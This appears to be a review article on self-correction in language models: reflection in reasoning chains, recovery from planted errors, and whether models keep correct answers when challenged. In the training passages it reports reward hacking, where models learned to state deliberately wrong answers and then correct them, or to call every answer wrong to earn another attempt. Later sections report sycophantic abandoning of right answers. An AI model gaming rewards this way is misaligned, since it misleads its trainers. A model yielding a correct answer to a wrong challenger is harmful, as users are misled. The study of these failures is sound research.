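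In PAG, a method from Jiang and colleagues, the model checks its first answer and revises it only if it finds an error. Training rewards each answer and each check separately, with no credit for what follows. Without this separation, the model learned to call every answer wrong, because that gave it another attempt. It learned to call every answer right when training rewarded only the final output.

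PAG raised Qwen2.5 1.5B from 62.2% to 65.2% on MATH problems. Jiang and colleagues do not report how many right answers the model changed to wrong ones, but their other figures limit how many wrong answers it could have corrected. The model rejected 65.8% of its wrong answers and 8.8% of its right ones, or about 25 and 5.5 out of every 100 problems. Even if it changed all 5.5 of those right answers to wrong ones, a net gain of 3 points means it corrected at most 8.5 of the 25 wrong answers. After this training, the model could detect most of its errors but corrected at most about a third of the ones it detected.

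Ding, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation*, found that reinforcement learning has few corrections to learn from in models that answer questions about images. When they added "Wait" to a reasoning model's answers, it changed 0.3% of them from wrong to right and 0.2% from right to wrong. They then tried a reward of 1 for correcting a wrong answer and 0.75 for giving two right ones. After about 200 training steps, the model began to reason correctly, state a wrong answer and then correct it, which earned the higher reward.

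Ding and colleagues first train the model only on its second answer, so training doesn't reward changes to the first. *MM-ReCoder* (2026), a method for turning charts into code, also begins this way. Ding and colleagues then create more examples of correction by combining first and second answers from different attempts at the same question. Across seven tests, the trained model averaged 71.7%, one percentage point above the best result from ordinary reinforcement learning. Combining answers at random gave 68.6%, so the choice of pairs mattered. But a second answer taken from a different attempt can't refer to the mistake in the first, so these examples may teach the model to solve the problem again after a wrong answer without identifying the mistake.

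Other recent papers measure correction in ways that miss cases where a model changes a right answer to a wrong one. *ScRPO* (2025) trains a model on a pool of its past errors and measures how many of those problems it now gets right. Because every original answer was wrong, the measure can't detect right answers being lost, and a fresh attempt would also have fixed some of the errors. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) counts how often the final answer is right when the model chooses to correct itself, including cases where the answer would have been right anyway. Its seven models all learned from the same collection of mistakes rather than from their own current ones. Qwen3 8B, one of the newer models, gained 0.6 points on average, or 1.3 when a stronger model also explained each mistake.

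## Do reasoning models correct their answers while they think?

Developers train reasoning models, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. These chains contain many phrases like "wait" and "let me check that again", and DeepSeek's 2025 report on its R1 model highlighted one as an "aha moment". Many people believe that such phrases mark the repair of errors, and that these repairs explain why reasoning models are so accurate. If so, the models already correct themselves without being asked, which is what the training methods above are meant to teach.

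### What happens after the first answer

A long chain of thought often reaches an answer several times. In the pencil example, a model might get 81, write "wait, let me check", redo the sum and get 81 again. Everything after the first candidate answer is called *reflection*. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured what reflection achieves in eight open reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters.

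The researchers collected 3,427 reasoning chains from each model on five sets of mathematics problems, including AIME and the easier MATH-500. Another language model marked every line that stated an answer to the question, and a program compared each answer with the known one. People checked 426 of the marked answers and agreed with 94% of the markings.

Kang and colleagues call a reflection *confirmatory* if the next candidate answer repeats the last one, whether right or wrong, and *corrective* if it replaces a wrong answer with a right one. Over 90% of reflections were confirmatory, and in most models under 2% were corrective. Reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy.

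The 2% figure is not a correction rate, though. A model that gets the right answer and confirms it five times adds five confirmatory reflections to the count, although it had nothing to correct. Another of their experiments gives a better estimate. They trained a small model to detect the first candidate answer while Qwen3 8B was writing, and ended the thinking there. Comparing the two accuracies gives the share of errors that reflection removes, after subtracting the right answers it spoils:

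| Test | Stopped at first answer (%) | Full reflection (%) | Net share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 82.1 | 19% |
| AIME 2025 | 65.0 | 70.8 | 17% |
| AMC | 90.0 | 93.0 | 30% |
| MATH-500 | 94.4 | 97.4 | 54% |
| OlympiadBench | 76.9 | 80.2 | 14% |
| Average | 80.9 | 84.7 | 20% |

These shares may be too high, because the detector could have stopped some chains before they reached a real answer. Even so, reflection seems to help, but inefficiently. Stopping at the first answer used 29.9% fewer tokens and lowered accuracy by 3.8 points. Kang and colleagues then added a second small model, which predicted from the question alone whether reflection would help. If so, the chain could continue to its third candidate answer. This version used 24.5% fewer tokens and lowered accuracy by 2.9 points.

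Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE*, report a worse result. They compared the first full solution in a chain with the later ones, on AIME 2025 and GPQA. When cases where both were right are excluded, a right first solution was followed by a wrong one in 13% to 21% of cases, and a wrong one by a right one in only 1% to 7%. If these were changes to the final answer, reflection would lower accuracy, yet Qwen3 8B, which both studies tested, gained from reflection in the other study. The results probably differ because Jiang and colleagues scored the later solutions rather than the final answer. A chain can include a wrong second solution and still end with the right answer it reached first.

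### Why reflective chains make good training examples

Kang and colleagues investigated why models learn so much from chains full of reflection when reflection changes so few answers. They took chains by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 8B that ended correctly and stated the right answer more than six times. They cut each chain after each of its first six candidate answers, then had the model that wrote it give a final answer from there. This produced six training sets, one for each cutoff. Each set had 28 million tokens, so the one with the shortest chains covered 6,754 problems and the one with the longest only 3,405.

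Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on each set. Models trained on chains with six candidates averaged 4.05 points higher accuracy than models trained on chains with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this difference and reflection for 0.3, although the models wrote 5,636 more tokens of reflection per problem. Kang and colleagues suggest that repeated checking shows a model several ways to solve the same problem, but they did not test this directly.

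Since all these chains had stated the right answer many times, they may have contained few corrections to learn from. To address this, the researchers found two chains for each of about 6,000 problems, one that corrected a wrong answer and one that only confirmed a right one. They then varied the mix from all confirmatory to all corrective. The chance that a right candidate followed a wrong one stayed between 5.0% and 5.9% for Llama and between 3.6% and 4.6% for Qwen, with no trend.

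Reinforcement learning had a similar effect in the two models tested before and after it. First answers improved by 7.7 points in the smaller model and 4.6 in the larger, while the gain from reflection grew by 0.1 and 0.3.

This isn't true of all reinforcement learning. *Confident First, Reflective Second* (2026) describes models that answer a question about a video, reflect, and may then change the answer. Rewarding the final answer turned their loss from reflection into a gain but left first answers no better. The formula for accuracy after revision helps explain this. It can be rearranged as

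final accuracy = c + A(1 − c − e)

where A is the accuracy of the first answers, c the correction rate and e the error introduction rate. Each extra point of first-answer accuracy therefore raises the reward by only 1 − c − e points, or 0.77 if c is 0.20 and e is 0.03. The better a model becomes at correcting itself, the less it gains from being right the first time.

### Repairs before the first answer

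The main objection to *First Try Matters* is that it counts corrections only after the first complete answer. If a model in the pencil example corrects 86 to 96 before it reaches 81, the method records a right first answer and no correction. Hard problems leave the most room for such repairs, because the first answer comes later in the chain. The training result could also mean that the models' first answers improved because the models got better at fixing mistakes along the way. The text before the first answer did not get longer, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

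Jiang and colleagues found that models repair mistakes much better at this early stage. They interrupted Qwen3 8B with a message that it had made an error near the start. While the model was still working on its first solution, it fixed the error 67.1% of the time. During later solutions, it appeared to fix the error but kept reasoning from it in 64.2% of cases, and refused to change anything in 31.1%. Because the message told the model about the error, these figures don't show how often it would notice one without being told.

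Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, cut reasoning chains about every 1,000 tokens, had the model continue from each cut, and counted how often it reached the right answer. This measure doesn't depend on candidate answers. In chains that ended correctly, the chance of success usually rose in several stages. Most self-corrections changed it little, some lowered it, and a few raised it a great deal. This is evidence that valuable repairs happen, but these results cover only successful chains, mostly from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, so they probably overstate the usual benefit.

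Wolf and colleagues also explain in theory why a few corrections might matter so much. In their model, each time reflection marks a step as wrong, that step becomes less likely in later attempts by a factor of e^−η, where η sets the strength of the update. Marking an early mistake makes every path that builds on it less likely, whereas marking a late step affects only a few endings. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and every wrong path branches in two at each early step. If reflection marks only steps in the second half, the chance of getting the first step right doesn't change for at least 2¹⁰ = 1,024 attempts. If reflection often finds the earliest mistake, the number of attempts needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, while for independent attempts it can grow exponentially. The theory assumes that models don't return to lines of reasoning they have rejected, but real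 models often do, and the researchers found that these loops caused many of the failures.

A wrong first step tends to lead to a wrong final answer. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 chains for each of 60 AIME problems. They treated everything before the first "Alternatively" as the first step, and had the model answer from that step alone. When this early answer was wrong, final accuracy was 40% lower on average for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (fine-tuned on R1's chains). The drop was 43% on the hardest group of problems and 33% on the easiest, so difficulty alone doesn't explain it. But a "first step" defined this way can be a whole attempt at the problem, so the result partly repeats the finding that first answers seldom change. Changing the number in a correct first step also lowered accuracy sharply, though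 testing recovery from planted errors requires separate controls.

### Why counts of backtracking mislead

Right answers usually come from chains with less backtracking. Hassid and colleagues counted words such as "wait", "but", "however" and "alternatively" in four models' solutions to competition problems:

| Model | Average count, right chains | Average count, wrong chains |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron 49B | 106 | 269 |
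| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | 95 | 352 |
| QwQ 32B | 182 | 269 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 188 | 323 |

Wrong chains also tend to be longer, and longer chains contain more of most words. When Hassid and colleagues compared chains of similar length, the correct ones still had fewer of these words in almost every case. The exception was DeepSeek-R1, the largest model in the study, on mathematics.

Even this comparison can't show that backtracking does harm, because hard problems cause both more backtracking and more wrong answers. Suppose a model faces 100 easy and 100 hard problems, and backtracking raises its chance of success from 90% to 95% on the easy ones and from 20% to 30% on the hard ones. The model backtracks on 10 of the easy problems and 80 of the hard ones. About 34 of the 90 chains with backtracking are right (37%), compared with 85 of the 110 without it (77%), so backtracking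 appears to halve accuracy even though it helps on both kinds of problem.

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, provide a real example. They used GPT-4o to find places where a model dropped one strategy for another, and found them in about 6% of more than a million chains. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, chains with such a shift were right 2.6% of the time and chains without one 16.4%. But this comparison combines mathematics and crosswords with a sliding-block puzzle that the model almost never solved, and the puzzle produced most of the shifts. On mathematics alone the gap was 18 points, and it fell to about 8 when they compared attempts at the same problem. The remaining 8 points don't prove harm either, since a model has more reason to change strategy once an attempt has gone wrong.

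*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) studied a 3.5-billion-parameter model that reasons without writing anything down. The model passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly, and the researchers could read its preferred answer after each pass. When the model was asked what starfish are classified as, its preferred answer changed from "fish" to "echinoderm".

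Cui and Ye counted a switch as backtracking if one option led for at least three passes and a different one later led for at least three and became the final answer. This happened in 32% of cases on 260 four-choice questions, and accuracy was 34% higher in those cases. In 72% of the switches, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, which suggests the model was moving away from a superficial match. But only 52% of the switches ended on the right answer. Cui and Ye did not block the switches to see what the model would have answered without them, so the higher accuracy might reflect which questions lead to switching.

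### Suppressing and inducing second thoughts

Experiments that change how much a model backtracks provide better evidence. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, prevented models from writing words such as "wait", "hmm", "but" and "check". On three mathematics tests, the accuracy of three models trained with reinforcement learning changed by −2 to +6 points, and their chains of thought became 13% to 31% shorter.

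The smaller Qwen3 models, which learned to reason by imitating larger ones, did much worse under the ban. They lost more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. They may depend more on backtracking, or the ban may have forced them to write text unlike anything in their training.

Banning the words did not stop the models from checking their work. In one example, Qwen3 32B still rejected a false solution and tested the remaining one in both original equations. Without the ban, it had worked through essentially the same algebra five times. The experiment therefore shows that much of the rechecking was unnecessary, but not that the models could do without correcting errors. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) supports this narrower conclusion. It suppressed "wait" only where the model gave the word a low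 probability, which was typical of reflections that only reaffirm an answer. This shortened the reasoning chains while maintaining performance. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) reduced reflection and backtracking by altering a small model's internal activity, and accuracy rose by up to 4.66 points.

Prompting models to reconsider their answers can also help. When d'Aliberti and Ribeiro asked their models to try again after the words "Wait, we need to reconsider", accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Their counts imply that the models corrected 23% of their wrong answers and changed 23% of their right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy rose despite these equal rates because two-thirds of the first answers were wrong.

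*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found that adding "Wait, let me verify each step" could greatly raise or lower scores, though it used only 40 questions per test. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 87.5% to 65.0% on a logic test and rose from 0% to 40% on GPQA. The starting score of zero is far below what guessing would produce, which again suggests that the first pass was faulty.

### Newer models

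Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *AhaPro*, tested eleven models on 400 rebus puzzles, in which the layout of words or pictures stands for a phrase. (The word "stand" written below "I" could mean "I understand".) These puzzles often require a solver to drop one interpretation for another, so they should favour backtracking. The table compares the first and last answers in the visible reasoning of five of the models:

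| Model | First answer (%) | Last answer (%) | c | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.5 | 15.9 | 11.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.6 | 19.4 | 6.5% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 42.2 | 42.8 | 4.0% | 4.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 52.5 | 55.3 | 11.8% | 5.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 50.0 | 58.4 | 22.8% | 5.9% |

All eleven models scored higher on their final answers than on their first, by 0.6 to 11.4 points, so newer models do correct some answers while they think. Most wrong first answers stayed wrong, however. The figures cover only chains in which both answers were visible. GPT-5.6 Sol showed about 105 characters of reasoning per puzzle, compared with about 19,000 for Kimi K3, so its real first answers may have come earlier, in hidden reasoning.

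Of the chains in which a model recognised a conflict between an answer and the clues, 33% to 67% contained no useful revision afterwards, depending on the model. The models also dropped 8% to 60% of the better interpretations they found.

Guo and colleagues tested whether earlier reasoning was holding two Qwen models back by deleting it at points where the models had noticed a conflict but still favoured a wrong answer. They kept the puzzle and a summary of the evidence. Without the earlier reasoning, Qwen 3.8 Max stuck with its wrong answer in 9% of cases rather than 48%, but found the right answer only slightly more often, in 16% of cases rather than 11%. Qwen 3.7 Plus showed the same pattern. Both models usually replaced the wrong answers they gave up with other wrong answers. The deletion also led to more errors where the models had been right.

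## Do models recover from an error placed in their reasoning?

Researchers test recovery by planting a mistake in a model's chain of thought, usually like this:

1. Let the model solve a problem, and keep its chain of thought.
2. Cut the chain at a chosen point and alter a step there.
3. Have the model continue from the altered text.
4. Check whether it still reaches the right answer.

In the pencil example, the model writes "12 × 8 = 96". The experimenter changes the 96 to 86, deletes everything after it and lets the model continue. The model followed the error if it answers 71 and recovered somehow if it answers 81.

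Accuracy alone can't show this, because it mixes how often a model goes wrong with how often it repairs the damage. Let m be the share of problems on which the model makes a mistake that would ruin its answer, and r the share of those mistakes that it repairs. Then

accuracy = 1 − m(1 − r)

A model that makes errors on 10% of problems and repairs none of them scores 90%, the same as a model that makes errors on 40% and repairs three-quarters of them. Planting an error in every chain sets the error rate, m, to 1, so the score equals the repair rate, r. But this r applies only to planted errors, which may be easier to repair than the model's own.

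### Altering one step of a model's own chain

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), von Recum, Girrbach and Akata ran this test on nine open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems, and cut each chain at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of its length. At each point they made seven alterations, some harmless and some misleading. The table also gives the mean and median change in chain length across the models.

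| Alteration | Average change in length | Median model |
|---|---|---|
| A correct step written by another model | +50% | +6% |
| The whole chain so far, reworded | +28% | −37% |
| Random characters scattered through the last step | +86% | +18% |
| An unrelated Wikipedia paragraph | +229% | +158% |
| A wrong step | +58% | +16% |
| A false mathematical fact | +64% | +20% |
| The opening of a chain on another topic | +96% | +35% |

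Each model then continued each altered chain eight times. Von Recum and colleagues counted the result as robust if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer. This criterion reduces the effect of chance but hides occasional failures. If each continuation has an 80% chance of being right, about 94% of chains would count as robust.

Most models nearly always passed. Larger models recovered more often than smaller ones, and early alterations did more harm than late ones. The strongest models also withstood repeated errors. On the logic problems, the researchers inserted up to five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. QwQ 32B's accuracy fell only from 99.8% after one wrong step to 99.1% after five, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model's fell from 63.4% to 45.6%.

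Recovery depended mainly on the model that continued the chain, not the one that started it. QwQ passed on 97% of the altered chains that the smallest model had started. The smallest model passed on only 67% of the altered chains that QwQ had started, slightly more than the 65% it passed on when continuing its own.

Some of the planted "errors" may have been harmless, though. Another language model wrote the wrong steps on request, and the one shown as an example in the paper is correct. The problem asks for a two-digit number that, with a 5 placed in front of it, becomes 12 less than nine times the original number. The supposedly wrong step says that 500 plus the number is 12 less than nine times the number, which is the equation needed.

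### Expressions of doubt

After an alteration, the models often wrote something like "Wait, no, that's not quite right". Von Recum and colleagues had a language model check the next 20 sentences for doubt about the earlier reasoning. In unaltered chains, 15.3% of sentences expressed doubt. The share rose sharply after every alteration except rewording, then returned to normal within about five sentences. The share was slightly higher in chains that reached a correct answer.

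To test whether doubt causes recovery, they added the word "Wait" after each alteration in the logic problems. This raised the pass rate by at most about one percentage point after a wrong step or a false fact, though there was little room for improvement. When the alteration was the opening of an unrelated chain, inserted at the 10% mark, adding "Wait" raised the pass rate by 20.5 points. Recovery without the extra word was therefore not near-perfect, since at least a fifth of those chains must have failed.

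Rewording the chain did the most consistent harm on the mathematics problems, although it was meant to preserve the content. Only 6.8% of the reworded sentences expressed doubt, as did 7.6% of the sentences the models wrote next. Seven of the nine models also wrote shorter chains. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that the rewording removed a cue that prompts models to check their work. But rewording changed every step up to the cut, while the other alterations changed only the last step or added one. And when GPT-5.1 compared 100 reworded mathematics chains with the originals, it rated 7 as not equivalent, so lost content may explain some of the harm. Adding "Wait" after an early rewording helped by 3 points, which suggests that missing doubt also explains some of it.

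Recovery can also make the reasoning much longer. The irrelevant Wikipedia paragraph more than tripled the average length of the chains, but two models account for much of this increase. One of them, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote about five times as much even after a correct step from another model, perhaps because any interruption made it start over. For the median model, a wrong step added only 16% to the chain, about a tenth of what the Wikipedia paragraph added.

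### Tests with worse results

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, placed unhelpful text at the very start of a model's thinking. They used four kinds:

- *Uninformative* thoughts were filler, such as "let me break this down step by step", with no content.
- *Irrelevant* thoughts solved a completely different question.
- *Misdirecting* thoughts solved a slightly different one. If the question asked for p(8) of a polynomial of degree 5, the text might work out p(6) of a polynomial of degree 3.
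- *Incorrect* thoughts were complete solutions to the right question with a wrong final answer.

All four lowered the accuracy of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, by up to 92% of its original value. The larger models nearly always answered no when asked whether an irrelevant thought addressed the question, but they often failed to act on this while reasoning.

Larger models did worse than smaller ones when the inserted text was only the first tenth of an irrelevant thought. The smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest, and two other model families showed a similar pattern. Yang and colleagues read 30 failures of the largest model (70 billion parameters). In 28 of them, it continued the irrelevant thought. In 29, it stopped to reconsider at least once, but only to check a detail of the wrong problem. Adding "But wait, let me think again" raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points after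 incorrect thoughts and full-length misdirecting ones, but the models still reached at most about half their normal accuracy.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models treat an error differently when it appears in their own reply. In one version, the user's message contains the question and a wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3. In the other, the same wrong answer stands at the beginning of the model's reply, and the model continues from there. Tsui defines the *blind spot* as

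1 − (accuracy after the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy after the error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its accuracy when an error is its own rather than the user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's and 20% of the time when it is the model's own has a blind spot of 75%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training, and Llama 3.1 8B had one of 97% on grade-school problems. For reasoning models it was small and sometimes negative, meaning they did better when the error was their own.

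The two versions differ in more than who seems to have made the error. After a user's message, the model begins a new reply and may solve the question again without noticing anything wrong, whereas after its own "The answer is 3", it may stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate these effects. *The Self-Correction Illusion*, which also changed the apparent source of an error, found a similar difference on a smaller set of tasks.

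However, the models could often correct the error when "Wait" was added after it, which reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With thinking switched off, adding "Wait" raised Qwen3 32B's accuracy from 4.5% to 79.3%, close to the 89.4% it reached with thinking on. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. The typical text in five ordinary collections of training examples contained no words such as "wait" or "however". In two large collections written by reasoning models, the typical text contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 texts from one of these two collections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

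Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models the beginning of a solution and asked them to complete it. They tested five kinds of damage on 100 GSM8K problems each. Wrong arithmetic did the most harm, lowering average accuracy by 18 points:

| Model | Accuracy after a sound start (%) | After a start with wrong arithmetic (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80 | 22 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95 | 39 |
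| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | 61 |
| GPT-4o mini | 98 | 73 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99 | 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98 | 99 |

Scores fell by 8.6 points when the units were changed partway, 2.8 when a false claim was attributed to the problem's author, 2.2 when steps were skipped and 0.4 when irrelevant material was added. Some of these figures reflect the scoring or the design more than the models' reasoning. GPT-4o mini lost a point for answering 9,600 seconds instead of 160 minutes, which is the same length of time. In the printed example of irrelevant additions, the supplied text already contains the complete solution, so the model only has to copy the answer.

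### Why the results disagree

Von Recum and Yang both tested R1-distilled models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, so the choice of models can't explain the gap between their results. But Yang's test damaged the reasoning far more. In most of von Recum's alterations, the model still had its own sound steps before the altered one, whereas in Yang's test it had none, and the full-length thoughts ended in a wrong conclusion. After a finished solution, little prompts a model to start another, much as the models in earlier experiments seldom changed their first answers.

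The two teams also chose nearly opposite problems. Von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that all nine models had solved, including the 1.5-billion-parameter one. Yang and colleagues took their incorrect thoughts from that same model, so they had to leave out every question it answered correctly in all five attempts.

Keeping only solved problems makes recovery look more common than it is. Suppose half of all problems are easy, with a 95% chance of success for any model, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. Suppose also that after an error, a model solves the problem again from scratch. Over the full set, it would recover 72.5% of the time. But if nine models try each problem independently, all nine will solve 63% of the easy ones and only 0.2% of the hard ones. The remaining problems are almost all easy, so the same model recovers on them about 95% of the time. Under the five-out-of-eight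 criterion, it would pass on more than 99% of them. The selection ensures that a wrong answer comes from the alteration and not from a problem the model couldn't solve anyway, but the results are weak evidence about recovery on harder problems.

The results agree better where the designs are similar. In Yang's test, unrelated thoughts distracted the larger models more than other kinds did. Von Recum's models also had trouble with an unrelated thought placed early, as the effect of "Wait" showed.

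Reasoning training explains much of the rest. The models with large blind spots in Tsui's experiment lacked it, as did several of the models with the worst results in *Fragile Thoughts*. Size matters too, since the strongest models in *Fragile Thoughts* lost few or no points. But those models received the damaged solution as part of their task. Most commercial services don't let outsiders write the beginning of a model's reasoning, so there is less evidence on how such models respond to errors in their own reasoning.

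### Did the model use the altered step?

A model may reach the right answer after an alteration because it noticed the error, or because it never relied on the written step. In the pencil example, it could read "12 × 8 = 86" and continue with "96 − 15 = 81" without comment. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, call this a *silent bypass*. They distinguish it from self-correction, in which the model points out the error, and error propagation, in which it follows the altered step to a wrong answer.

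Researchers altered one step in correct solutions from each model and measured how often the error propagated. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and BIG-Bench Hard is a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Error propagation (%) | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9 | 22.3 | 40.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 62.8 | 65.5 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 5.1 | 2.7 | 16.8 |

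On GSM8K, Gemma almost always recovered, but it pointed out the error in only 1.6% of cases and carried on as if nothing had changed in 94.5%. When Jia and Mu altered numbers in harder arithmetic problems, 64.5% of the errors propagated, almost regardless of the size of the change. Their explanation is that a model can do easy arithmetic without its written steps but depends on them for hard arithmetic. A high recovery rate on easy problems is therefore weak evidence that a model detects errors.

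The propagation rates are more reliable than the split between bypass and self-correction. A language model sorted the cases, and the share of successful continuations it classed as bypasses ranged from 4% to 89% depending on its instructions. Two people who checked a sample judged many of the model's "self-corrections" to be bypasses. They also found less propagation on BIG-Bench Hard, 24% instead of 44% in a random subsample, though this was still more than on the other two tests.

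Silent bypass probably doesn't explain all of von Recum's results. Reasoning models often expressed doubt after an alteration, and Jia and Mu's R1-distilled model propagated fewer errors than their other two models on the harder tests. But doubt doesn't always mean a model has found an error. After a correct step from another model, one of von Recum's models wrote "Wait, actually, that's correct", so unfamiliar wording may be enough to trigger doubt.

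### Corrections that appear only in the final answer

A reasoning model's final answer usually includes a short worked solution. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that this solution can contradict the chain of thought. In one problem, ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and their owner eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The researchers started the chain of thought with the error 3 + 4 = 6. The model continued with 16 − 6 = 10 and concluded that she earns $20. Then, in its final answer, it wrote 3 + 4 = 7 and 16 − 7 = 9, and correctly gave $18.

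On 55% to 78% of GSM8K problems with a planted error, three R1-distilled models gave the correct final answer without correcting the error in the chain. They corrected it within the chain less than 6% of the time. Qwen3 4B corrected the error in the chain in 43% of cases and in the final answer alone in 20%. Phan and colleagues call correction in the final answer alone a hidden critique ability, meaning that the model detects the error internally but the chain doesn't mention it.

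The simpler explanation is that the model ignores its chain and solves the problem again in the final answer. To test this, Phan and colleagues hid the question, leaving only the faulty chain. The R1 models still gave the right final answer 41% to 67% of the time, so they could work from the chain, but this doesn't prove that they use it when they can see the question. The chain still contained the 3 and the 4, and a model that adds them again will get 7 whether or not it noticed the mistake. When the researchers ended the thinking right after the planted error, the four models were right 67% to 81% of the time, which is also consistent with solving the problem again.

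Changing the models' internal activity gave better evidence for an internal signal. The researchers recorded this activity while models wrote right answers after faulty reasoning and after sound reasoning, and took the average difference. Adding this difference to Qwen3 4B's activity raised its accuracy on GSM8K problems with planted errors from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50%, so the signal affects recovery. On ordinary problems, however, adding it raised accuracy in only 7 of 16 comparisons. In a similar experiment with Gemma, Jia and Mu could often predict from the model's activity whether an error would propagate, but changing that activity prevented at most a quarter of the failures.

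### Planted errors and a model's own

Recovery was much rarer when the models made the mistakes themselves. On unaltered GSM8K problems, the R1-distilled model with 8 billion parameters reached a wrong conclusion in its chain 17.5% of the time, and its final answer was right in about 11% of those cases. Across the four models that Phan and colleagues tested, the final answer was right in 5% to 11% of the cases where the chain went wrong without an inserted error.

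Tsui found a similar range by collecting errors that models had made and left uncorrected, then showing them to models as if a user had written them. The models corrected 4.3% to 10.8% of these errors. That is a lower bound on how many they could have caught, but it is far below what results with planted errors would suggest. Wu and colleagues found the same gap in their training experiment. A planted error is usually a slip in a problem the model can solve, so the model can correct it by solving the problem again. A model's own errors tend to occur where it lacks the knowledge or has misread the question, so a second attempt is likely to go wrong in the same way.

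## Does a model keep a correct answer when it is challenged?

A model is always right to revise when researchers have planted an error, but an objection from a user or another model may be wrong. Suppose a model has correctly answered 81 in the pencil example and the user insists on 71. A model that always gives in looks excellent when its critic is right, but here it would drop the correct answer.

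In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) had four small models answer questions, then showed them the answers of six simulated peers. Qwen2.5 7B corrected 98.2% of its wrong answers when all six peers were right, but it also abandoned 95.5% of its right answers when all six gave the same wrong one, so its high correction rate came from copying. A wrong retraction is also easy to miss, because a user who doubts a correct answer is the person least equipped to notice the mistake, according to *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale* (2026).

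### Early evidence

In 2023, Philippe Laban and colleagues responded to models' answers with only "are you sure?". *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reports that ten models changed an average of 46% of their answers across seven tasks, although the question contained no new information. Also in 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues traced such changes to training that rewards agreeable answers.

Another 2023 experiment, by Boshi Wang and colleagues, challenged models with arguments instead of expressions of doubt. After the tested model had answered correctly, ChatGPT played a user who defended an invalid solution, and both ChatGPT and GPT-4 often came to accept that solution. The user was always wrong, so the experiment tested only whether the models kept their correct answers. SycEval, a 2025 test, counted changes in each direction, and *PARROT* (2025) reports that most of the changes under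 pressure went from wrong to right. The number of changed answers alone is therefore a poor measure of harm.

Some later models change their answers less often when a user merely expresses doubt. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers, while a false counter-claim changed 15% to 34%. The models and questions differ from Laban's, so comparing the figures does not establish a trend.

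### The disagreement probe

In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) describe the *disagreement probe*, a test built at Microsoft Research that scores both whether a model keeps its answer when it is right and whether it yields when the challenger is right. The probe has 327 questions and 17 challengers. Fifteen challengers are other models, from small open ones to frontier systems such as GPT-5.6 Sol. The other two are a frozen copy of the tested model's starting version and the model's own critique. The tested model answers each question once, every challenger responds to that same answer, and the researchers know which side is right.

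Qwen3-8B ended on the right answer 53.3% of the time when it was initially right and the challenger was wrong, and 84.1% of the time when it was initially wrong and the challenger was right. For Gemma 2 9B, the corresponding figures were 25.1% and 93.2%.

The two numbers in each pair have to be read together, because a model that accepted every challenge would also score high on the second. Suppose a model accepts any challenge with probability s, whether the challenge is right or wrong. It then keeps a right answer against a wrong challenge at a rate of 1 − s and accepts a right challenge at a rate of s, so the two rates add up to 100%. A model with perfect judgement would reach 200%. Gemma's rates add up to 118%. It gave up its right answer 75% of the time when the challenger was wrong and adopted the right answer 93% of the time when the challenger had it, so whether the challenge was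 right made little difference. Qwen's rates add up to 137%, which is still closer to 100% than to 200%.

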